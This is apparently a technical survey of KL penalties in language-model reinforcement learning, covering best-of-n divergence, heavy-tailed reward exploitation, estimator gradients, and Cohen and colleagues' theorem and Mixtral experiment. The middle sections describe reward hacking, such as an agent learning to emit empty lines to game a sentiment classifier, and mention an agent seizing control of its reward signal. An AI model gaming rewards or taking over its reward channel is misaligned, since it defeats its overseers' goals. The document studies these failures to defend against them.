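Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of responses without training, and the new distribution's KL from the reference has a simple formula, which helps in judging how large a given KL value is.

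Rank the reference model's responses by reward, so that a random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$, and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Ten nats correspond to taking the best of about 60,000 responses. At $\beta = 0.04$, one unit of reward offsets 25 nats, which correspond to taking the best of about 200 billion.

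The derivation assumes that the ranks vary continuously, so the formula is exact only in the limit where no single response has appreciable probability and no two responses tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula is in general an upper bound, though many papers have used it as an equality. If every response has probability at most $\delta$ and all rewards differ, the true KL is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ below the formula, so the formula is accurate when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. In their counterexample, two responses are equally likely, so the KL never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

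Ties also make the formula overstate the divergence. With a 0/1 reward, a reference success rate of 5% and $n = 100$, the formula gives 3.62 nats. If the program breaks ties at random, the true divergence is 2.94 nats, and it can never exceed the 3.00 nats needed for certain success.

Comparing a trained policy with best-of-$n$ can also make the policy look safer than it is. A best-of-$n$ response can fall in $S$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples does, so best-of-$n$ sampling can multiply an event's probability by at most $n$. With $n = 60{,}000$, a one-in-a-million event happens at most 6% of the time. A trained policy with the same KL of 10 nats could produce that event 76% of the time, because the KL limits the average log-ratio but not individual ratios.

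### Rare responses with very large rewards

An event that stays fairly rare adds few nats to the divergence, so a policy can exploit it despite the penalty if its reward is large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the penalty fails to prevent this. They write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error of the reward model.

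The condition concerns how quickly very large values become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's responses have heavy-tailed rewards, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a policy with an expected reward above $M$ and a KL below $\varepsilon$.

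The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of a reward above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the expected reward. The KL divergence is about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows if the reward is heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy raises that probability from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail is $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% takes 9.9 nats, and a higher threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

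Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, with a proof that bounds the sequence-level KL. They also show that if $V$ is light-tailed, its average approaches its average under the reference model as the KL goes to zero. The policy can then have a very large measured reward with almost no improvement in quality. Under the regularized objective, a heavy tail makes $Z$ infinite at every $\beta$, so there is no optimal policy.

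A light-tailed error is not sufficient for a good outcome. If the error is also independent of quality, the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, and lowering $\beta$ raises average quality as long as $Z$ stays finite. But real reward models probably make errors that depend on the response's quality, and the paper gives a small example where this dependence removes the gain. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and it is exactly zero elsewhere. Extremely high measured rewards then come almost entirely from responses of middling quality with large positive errors, so average quality returns to zero as selection for high reward gets stronger.

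#### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

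Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring inputs with an adversarial method that edits tokens step by step. The chat model's log-probability for the best input they found is about −1,340, so a policy that produces it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in expected reward.

The evidence comes from only two small models, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A light-tailed total reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. A reward model that reads a limited number of tokens has bounded outputs, so in practice the problem depends on whether its largest outputs are big enough to matter. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the problem cannot occur, because by Pinsker's inequality the expected reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Kwa and colleagues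 conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works with flawed rewards, and they suspect that the over-optimization seen in training experiments comes from errors that depend on quality.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL with a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures that can weight large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the policy. In the example with tail $t^{-3}$, the change with a KL of 0.15 nats has an order-2 divergence of 11.5, and the change with a KL of 0.0003 nats has one of 18.4. Exploiting extreme rewards therefore requires a larger order-2 divergence as they become rarer. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence rules out unbounded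 reward for sub-Weibull tails, a class that includes some heavy tails.

### A reference model that only imitates trusted people

All these bounds compare the policy with the reference model, which imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its training data and may assign some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer can exploit this probability even under a strict KL limit.

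KL has no triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee that a third is small. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while the reference model and the policy both take it 1% of the time and otherwise match the people. The policy's KL from the reference model is zero, and the people's KL from the reference model, which imitation training tries to reduce, is about 0.01 nats, but the policy's KL from the people is infinite.

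#### The theorem on unprecedented events

The main theorem concerns an agent that takes actions and receives observations in one long sequence. Trusted humans chose the first actions. The reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts the next action by averaging over all computer programs that could be generating the actions. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, which the data then raise or lower. The agent maximizes a utility function subject to a cap on its lifetime KL, the total over all its remaining actions under the least favourable observations.

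Now suppose that something happens which has never happened before in the agent's history. According to the theorem, there is a policy from that moment on with nearly the highest achievable utility and a KL from the imitator of at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats. Here $\Delta$ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the utility function and the target level of utility, plus a constant. (The preprint's statement divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying. That bound is looser, and the proof supports the tighter one.)

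The proof builds a modified copy of each program in the imitator's mixture. The copy behaves like the original until the event occurs and then maximizes the utility. This modification takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so the copy's initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two make identical predictions before the event, so their relative weight stays the same until then. When the event occurs, programs that predict utility-maximizing behaviour therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator then gives any subsequent sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximizing policy does, so the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's never exceeds $\Delta \log 2$.

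This bound does not grow with the number of actions. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the total divergence is at most 69 nats, or an average of 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event occurs, the agent can imitate the reference model and use none of its KL budget.

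The result is worrying only if near-maximal utility is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get a high reward is to take control of the reward signal. The agent must also be able to find such a strategy. The ideal imitator is not computable, and a trained network may give simple behaviour far less weight than the proof requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of the negative result.

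They don't blame the choice of KL for the failure. If one limits total variation instead, only the actions that maximize utility become more probable, even when the reference policy is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the reference policy still have zero probability after fine-tuning.

#### The Mixtral experiment

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that also served as the reference. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent's reward was the score, from 0 to 1, that a sentiment classifier gave each reply. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

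The usual fixed penalty per nat was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The team instead built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget per episode and that determined how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained it with PPO for six million steps, gradually raising the budget to its final value over the first half. They did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

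With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher led to an empty line from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more exchanges into the episode. It used most of its KL budget on the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral predicted more empty lines, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

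GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the base model's transcripts more complex or unpredictable in 71.0% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 96.0% of those with the 20-nat agent.

The team then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, whereas they should have become less frequent if per-token KL determined how strange the behaviour looked. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL.

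They also estimate how far the agent is from human behaviour. A policy that always does something that humans do once in 22,000 conversations has a KL of 10 nats from them, and repeated silence from a teacher is probably rarer than that. The agent's KL from humans would then exceed 10 nats, although its KL from Mixtral does not. This is a guess, since nobody measured how often such conversations occur, and it needs stronger assumptions if the agent behaves this way only occasionally. If the agent does something in half of its episodes, the two-outcome bound gives 10 nats only if humans do it about once in two billion conversations.

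The experiment supports the theory's claim that an optimizer can redirect an imitator to simple behaviour with little KL divergence. It does not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple in general, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak to validate the full theorem. Mixtral's tendency to continue a repeated pattern is enough to explain why staying silent adds little KL divergence.

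### Proposed remedies

Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the human data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so a policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is also within $b$ nats of the humans. Without this property, closeness to the imitator would not guarantee closeness to the humans, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The set includes the true explanation with high probability if its threshold for plausibility is low enough.

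Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. It can also refuse to act and ask for help instead, although the probability of this falls towards zero over time. The team suggests an ensemble of models as a possible approximation but is reluctant to endorse using one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, including to high-level summaries of the text, because strange behaviour with a low KL may look strange in summary. A summary discards information, so the KL between the two models' summaries can't exceed the KL between their full responses. The two-outcome bound is the extreme case, where the summary records only whether the response is in $S$. A penalty on summaries would therefore need its own, larger coefficient to add much to the penalty on full responses.

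*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an approach without a KL limit. Its Bayesian agent assigns some probability to very large negative rewards, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes that might lead to such a loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never brings about an event with a simple, checkable description unless a mentor has already done so. The agent's average performance still approaches that of its best mentor.

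## Analysis of the estimators: what each measures and what gradient it gives

The limits that a KL budget places on a policy apply to the exact divergence, but a training program has only estimates computed from sampled responses. It uses these estimates to report how far the policy has moved and to keep the policy near the reference model. An estimator can measure the divergence accurately and still fail to keep the policy near the reference, because the penalty acts on the policy through the estimate's gradient, not its value.

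### Three estimates at one token

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas that are now standard:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The program evaluates the estimators on an outcome sampled from the policy. For a single token, $k_1$ is the log-ratio $\ell_t$ from the earlier sections.

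Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the first token is drawn | Value if the second is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

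The average of $k_1$ is correct by definition, but individual values change sign and vary by far more than the quantity they estimate. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but its average is 11% too low. This error shrinks quickly as the policy approaches the reference model. Under the policy, the average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi = e^{-k_1}$ is exactly 1. Expanding the exponential for small $k_1$ gives $1 - \mathbb{E}[k_1] + \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[k_1^2] \approx 1$, so the average of $k_1$ is close to $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[k_1^2]$, which is the average of $k_2$.

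$k_3$ adds a control variate, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$, to $k_1$. The added term averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and it tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, which cancels some of the noise. $k_3$ is never negative because $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times the true KL for $k_1$, 1.73 times for $k_2$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ was also off by 25% at 0.5 nats.

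The estimator $k_3$ loses its advantage at larger divergences. For these normal distributions, the variance is $2\,\mathrm{KL}$ for $k_1$ and $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}} - 1 - 2\,\mathrm{KL}$ for $k_3$, and the two are equal at a KL of about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, the standard deviation of $k_1$ equals the true KL, while that of $k_3$ is 3.5 times as large. This happens because $k_3$ includes the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which is enormous when a sample is much less likely under the policy than under the reference. When $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −5, $k_3$ is 142, but when it is +5, $k_3$ is only 4.

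### Whole responses

A program can apply $k_3$ to each token and add up the results, or apply it once to the ratio of the whole response's probabilities:

$$\sum_t \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - 1 + \ell_t\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - 1 + \sum_t \ell_t.$$

The sum of per-token $k_3$ and the $k_3$ of the whole-response ratio are both unbiased for the sequence-level KL, but the second is useless for long responses because multiplying the per-token ratios makes its variance too large. For 20 independent tokens, each like the one in the table, the total KL is 3.85 nats. The standard deviation is 2.5 for the sum of $k_1$, 0.9 for the sum of $k_3$, and about 87 for $k_3$ of the whole-response ratio.

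Amini and colleagues measured the second version, $k_3$ of the whole-response ratio, on their fine-tuned GPT-2 model. With one response for each of 512 prompts, the $k_1$ estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The $k_3$ estimate averaged 6.28, which is too low, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The difference of 0.48 between the averages implies that the sampled ratios $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. A sample that misses the rarest responses would have the same effect, since much of the ratio's average comes from negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the fine-tuned one hardly ever does. Tuning the coefficient on the added term brought the standard deviation back to 0.16, no better than $k_1$ alone. These results are not evidence against the usual practice of summing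 $k_3$ over tokens, which avoids multiplying the per-token ratios together.

The same paper's remedy is to sum exact per-token KLs, as in the three-response example, computing each one over the whole vocabulary at a sampled prefix. This is called the Rao–Blackwellized estimator, after a general theorem that replacing a random quantity with its average, given part of what is random, never increases its variance. In the one-token example it returns 0.193 every time. With longer responses it still varies because the prefixes are sampled, but on the film reviews the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as if the number of samples had been doubled.

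The extra arithmetic is small because a model already computes its whole next-token distribution to sample. However, the program has to handle every entry of both distributions at each position, whereas $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ need only the two probabilities of the sampled token.

### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the policy's parameters twice, through the formula for $k$ and through the probabilities of the outcomes. Differentiating the product gives

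$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla k(y) + \sum_y k(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla \log \pi].$$

The first term is the direct part, and the second comes from the sampling. When the penalty is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the direct part, because it treats the sampled tokens as given. When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only the sampling part. An unbiased estimate guarantees only that the sum of the two parts is the gradient of the KL, not that either part alone is.

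The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over samples from the policy is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

In the one-token example, let the single parameter be the log-odds of the first token. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second, and the exact gradient of the reverse KL is 0.222. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers the first token's probability towards 0.5.

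| Estimator | Average gradient in the reward | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | −0.078 | 0.300 |

#### $k_1$ and $k_2$

The reference model does not depend on the parameters, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi$. Putting $k_1$ in the loss therefore gives a gradient that does not involve the reference model, averages zero, and adds only noise. The correct gradient comes entirely from the dependence of the sampling distribution on the parameters, so putting $k_1$ in the reward is correct.

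The squared estimate has gradient $\nabla k_2 = k_1 \nabla \log \pi$, the same quantity that putting $k_1$ in the reward produces. Tang and Munos point out the irony that $k_2$, the only biased estimate of the three, is also the only one that gives the correct gradient when differentiated. This holds for a single token, or for the square of a whole response's log-ratio.

#### $k_3$ in the loss

Differentiating $k_3$ gives

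$$\nabla k_3 = \left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right) \nabla \log \pi.$$

The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the ratio converts an average under the policy into one under the reference model. The result is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla \log \pi]$, the gradient of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL). In the example this gradient is 0.300, a third larger than the correct value.

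Tang and Munos also multiply the control variate by an arbitrary factor. The estimate of the KL value stays unbiased for every factor, but the gradient of the loss is that factor times the forward-KL gradient, so the entire regularizing effect comes from a term meant to reduce noise. They consider this a bug, but report that Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, noticed the same switch from reverse to forward KL and treated it as one possible design. Both positions are defensible, because a forward-KL penalty is a legitimate regularizer and is a bug only if the goal is the tilted distribution.

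#### $k_3$ in the reward

The two parts of the gradient must sum to the reverse-KL gradient, and the direct part is the forward-KL gradient. The sampling part is therefore the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, as Shah and colleagues derive. Near the reference model these two gradients are almost equal, so the sampling part barely pulls the policy toward the reference. If the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the correct gradient is 0.0497, but using $k_3$ in the reward gives −0.0003.

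The remainder can also point the wrong way, as it does at 0.8 and 0.2, where the policy writes the second token too rarely. $k_1$ is negative for that token, so it acts as a bonus and makes the token more common again. $k_3$ is never negative and is largest for the tokens that the policy has suppressed, so training suppresses them further, which increases their penalty. $k_2$ in the reward has the same fault. With other reference probabilities, the remainder can have either sign. Shah and colleagues saw full or partial collapse in training with $k_3$ in the reward.

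Each row of the table sums to the gradient of that estimator's average, so a program that puts $k_3$ in both places gets −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222. Shah and colleagues note that any unbiased estimate can be used in both places this way when the samples come from the current policy.

### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

A different gradient leads to a different policy. With a forward-KL penalty over whole responses, the policy maximizes

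$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Setting the derivative equal to a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives $r + \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi = \lambda$, and so

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

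The reward now enters through a fraction instead of an exponential, which changes the meaning of $\beta$. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference model succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.04$, the tilted distribution fails about once in 3.8 billion attempts, while the forward-KL optimum fails 3.8% of the time. The forward-KL failure rate falls only in proportion to $\beta$ as $\beta$ shrinks, because the forward KL heavily penalizes any policy that assigns very low probability to responses the reference model often gives. At $\beta = 0.5$, the forward-KL optimum succeeds more often than the tilted distribution, 55% of the time compared with 28%. A value of $\beta$ tuned for one penalty is therefore not suitable for the other.

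### What per-token losses leave out

For a whole response, the correct gradient multiplies the total log-ratio by the gradient of the response's log-probability:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{s} \ell_s\right)\left(\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right].$$

Consider one pair of positions. If $s$ comes before $t$, the prefix at $t$ already fixes $\ell_s$, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the next token is zero, so the pair contributes nothing. Dropping all such pairs leaves what Tang and Munos call the cumulative estimator:

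$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\right) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient term for each token is weighted by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. PPO with the penalty in the reward weights tokens this way when neither discounting nor the value function shortens the sum.

A loss made of separate per-token terms keeps only the terms with $s = t$. For example, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \ell_t^2$ lacks the products of log-ratios at different positions that appear in $\frac{1}{2}(\sum_t \ell_t)^2$. The derivatives of those products include the effect of each token on later ones.

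In the three-response example, with the policy at the tilted distribution for $\beta = 0.5$, the gradient of the KL with respect to the log-odds of B at the first token is 0.212. The first token's own KL contributes 0.116, and the 0.408 nats of KL after B contribute 0.096. A per-token loss leaves out the 0.096, which is 45% of the total. Computing the per-token KLs exactly instead of estimating them from samples does not recover this term if the program differentiates only those KLs, because the term comes from changes in how often the policy reaches each prefix.

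The same applies to the choice to stop. Suppose continuing a response means 500 more tokens at 0.01 nats each. The cumulative estimator counts those 5 nats against the token that continues the response, which is equivalent to reducing its reward by 0.2 at $\beta = 0.04$. A per-token loss penalizes that token only for its own log-ratio, so it does not discourage length itself.

Suppose training could set the probabilities at every prefix independently. Per-token $k_2$ in the loss would then lead to the policy from the earlier section in which B gets credit for the later reward but not for the later penalty. Per-token $k_3$ would lead to a policy that gives token $v$ probability $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)/(\lambda - Q(v))$ at each prefix, where $Q(v)$ is the average reward after that token and $\lambda$ differs between prefixes. The last column gives each policy's score under the intended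 objective, which uses the reverse KL over whole responses.

| Penalty, with $\beta = 0.5$ | A | BC | BD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.379 | 0.341 | 0.280 | 0.139 |
| $k_2$ in the loss, per token | 0.289 | 0.391 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| $k_3$ in the loss, per token | 0.270 | 0.303 | 0.428 | 0.112 |
| $k_3$ of the whole-response ratio, in the loss | 0.239 | 0.215 | 0.546 | 0.061 |

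This loss mixes the two directions of the KL divergence, so the third row differs from both the tilted distribution and the forward-KL optimum over responses (fourth row).

Putting $k_3$ in the reward penalizes each token for its effect on the rest of the response, which a per-token loss omits, because the later values of $k_3$ average to the later KLs. However, the token's own $k_3$ term gives almost no gradient toward the reference policy.

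### Reducing noise without changing the objective

The cumulative estimator is unbiased but noisy, since an early token's weight contains hundreds or thousands of later log-ratios. Amini and colleagues derive a less noisy version, with two terms for each position:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\nabla D(y_{<t}) + D(y_{<t})\, \nabla \log \pi(y_{<t} \mid x)\right].$$

The first term is the gradient of the exact per-token KL at a fixed prefix. The second accounts for the probability of reaching that prefix, and a program that only differentiates the Rao–Blackwellized estimate omits it. The full gradient, with both terms, has an average squared error that is provably never larger than that of the whole-response $k_1$ version.

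Subtracting a baseline also reduces noise. For each response, Tang and Munos take the total log-ratio and subtract the average total of the other responses to the same prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because $\mathbb{E}[c\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = 0$ for any number $c$ that does not depend on the response $y$.

A constant for each token is another matter. If responses vary in length, it adds up to $cT$, and

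$$\mathbb{E}[c\,T\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = c\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[T],$$

which is the gradient of a reward or penalty on length. The $-1$ in $k_3$ shows how large the effect can be. The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ averages 1 at every token, and the $-1$ cancels it. If a program with the penalty in the reward left out the $-1$ as an irrelevant constant, then at $\beta = 0.04$ a 500-token response would incur an extra penalty of about 20, when a correct answer earns 1. Shah and colleagues omit the $-1$ in their expression for this placement, which is valid only if all responses have the same length. Their conclusion about the reverse and forward gradients holds for variable lengths as well, provided the $-1$ stays.

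### Samples from an older policy

When the responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the token-level importance ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ corrects the value of an estimate only in part, as in the earlier example. If the penalty is in the loss, the ratio also changes the gradient. Because $\nabla w = w\, \nabla \log \pi$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(w\, k_3) = w\left(k_3 + 1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla \log \pi = w\, k_1\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

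This averages to the reverse-KL gradient at that prefix when tokens are sampled from the older policy. Differentiating the ratio adds the term that accounts for the sampling distribution's dependence on the policy, which $k_3$ in the loss otherwise lacks. $w\,k_1$ has the same average gradient, since $\nabla(w\,k_1) = w(k_1 + 1)\nabla\log\pi$ and the term from the extra 1 averages to zero. Shah and colleagues credit this result to Zhang and colleagues.

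The ratio therefore matters even when the samples come from the current policy and $w$ equals 1. A program that replaces it with 1 or treats it as a constant gets the forward-KL gradient again. When the ratio is kept and differentiated, $k_3$ in the loss has the same average gradient as per-token $k_2$ on fresh samples, so training would move toward the second row of the table above instead of the third, but still not reach the first.

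This requires the noisy whole-response weights described earlier. Amini and colleagues point out that, because the samples no longer depend on the parameters, ordinary automatic differentiation of the weighted total gives the full gradient, including the effect on later tokens.

### Adding the later terms to GRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, separate the mismatch between policies from the missing later terms. Correcting for an older policy does not create the missing terms, and adding them is worthwhile even if every sample is fresh. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts the cumulative penalty:

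$$\hat A_t = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} - \beta \sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s.$$

The sum uses log-ratios from the time of sampling, so it requires no further passes through either model. The PPO importance ratio multiplies the whole advantage, so the penalty gets the same token-level correction as the reward. Clipping also applies to both, so if a token's importance ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction that its advantage favours, neither the reward nor the penalty contributes a gradient at that token.

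Yao and colleagues prove a more general result for penalties that sum any convex function of the token ratio. Each token's weight is a term for its own ratio plus the sum of all later penalties. For $k_3$, the own term is $k_1$ and the later terms are $k_3$ values. Yao and colleagues prefer to use $k_1$ for the later terms too, because a sum of $k_3$ values is never negative and so always pushes the token's probability down. But at any given prefix, the later $k_1$ and $k_3$ values have the same average, which is also never negative. Their objection therefore concerns noise in finite samples, since both choices have the same objective.

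They also tried to centre the $k_3$ sum by subtracting the batch's average per-token KL times the number of tokens remaining. This did not improve results, and they suspect the baseline was too coarse. A more basic problem is that the number of tokens remaining depends on the current token. The subtraction takes the same constant off every token's penalty, so it rewards longer responses by $\beta$ times the average per-token KL for each extra token.

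#### The effect of GRPO's normalization

FRPO adds the penalty after the normalization because dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the limit of large groups, the normalized update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so normalization multiplies the reward's gradient by two at a success rate of 50% and by ten at 1%. It doesn't change the size of a penalty added outside it. The same $\beta$ therefore restrains the policy much less on hard prompts, whether the penalty is in the loss or in FRPO's advantage.

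This also changes the optimum. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the quantity $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ minus the KL penalty keeps rising until the policy always writes BD, whereas the tilted distribution gives BD a probability of 28%. In real training, a group in which every response succeeds gives no reward gradient, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect more than its size.

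Yao and colleagues argue that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization is wrong, since it alters the group's mean and standard deviation, and all their runs of this kind collapsed. It is wrong for the arcsine objective, but the update has the right direction for the original regularized objective, because for one prompt and a large group the average update is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ divided by the standard deviation of the net reward. At the tilted distribution, which is the policy's target under that objective, every response has the same net reward. The standard deviation therefore goes to zero as the policy approaches the target, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining noise. This may have contributed to the collapse. A method that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid this amplification.

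## Training experiments that compare estimators

According to the gradient calculations, only putting $k_1$ in the reward should lead to the tilted distribution when the samples are fresh. This prediction concerns averages over many samples, so it doesn't establish how much this choice matters in a run of a few hundred updates with a handful of responses per prompt.

### Models small enough for exact calculation

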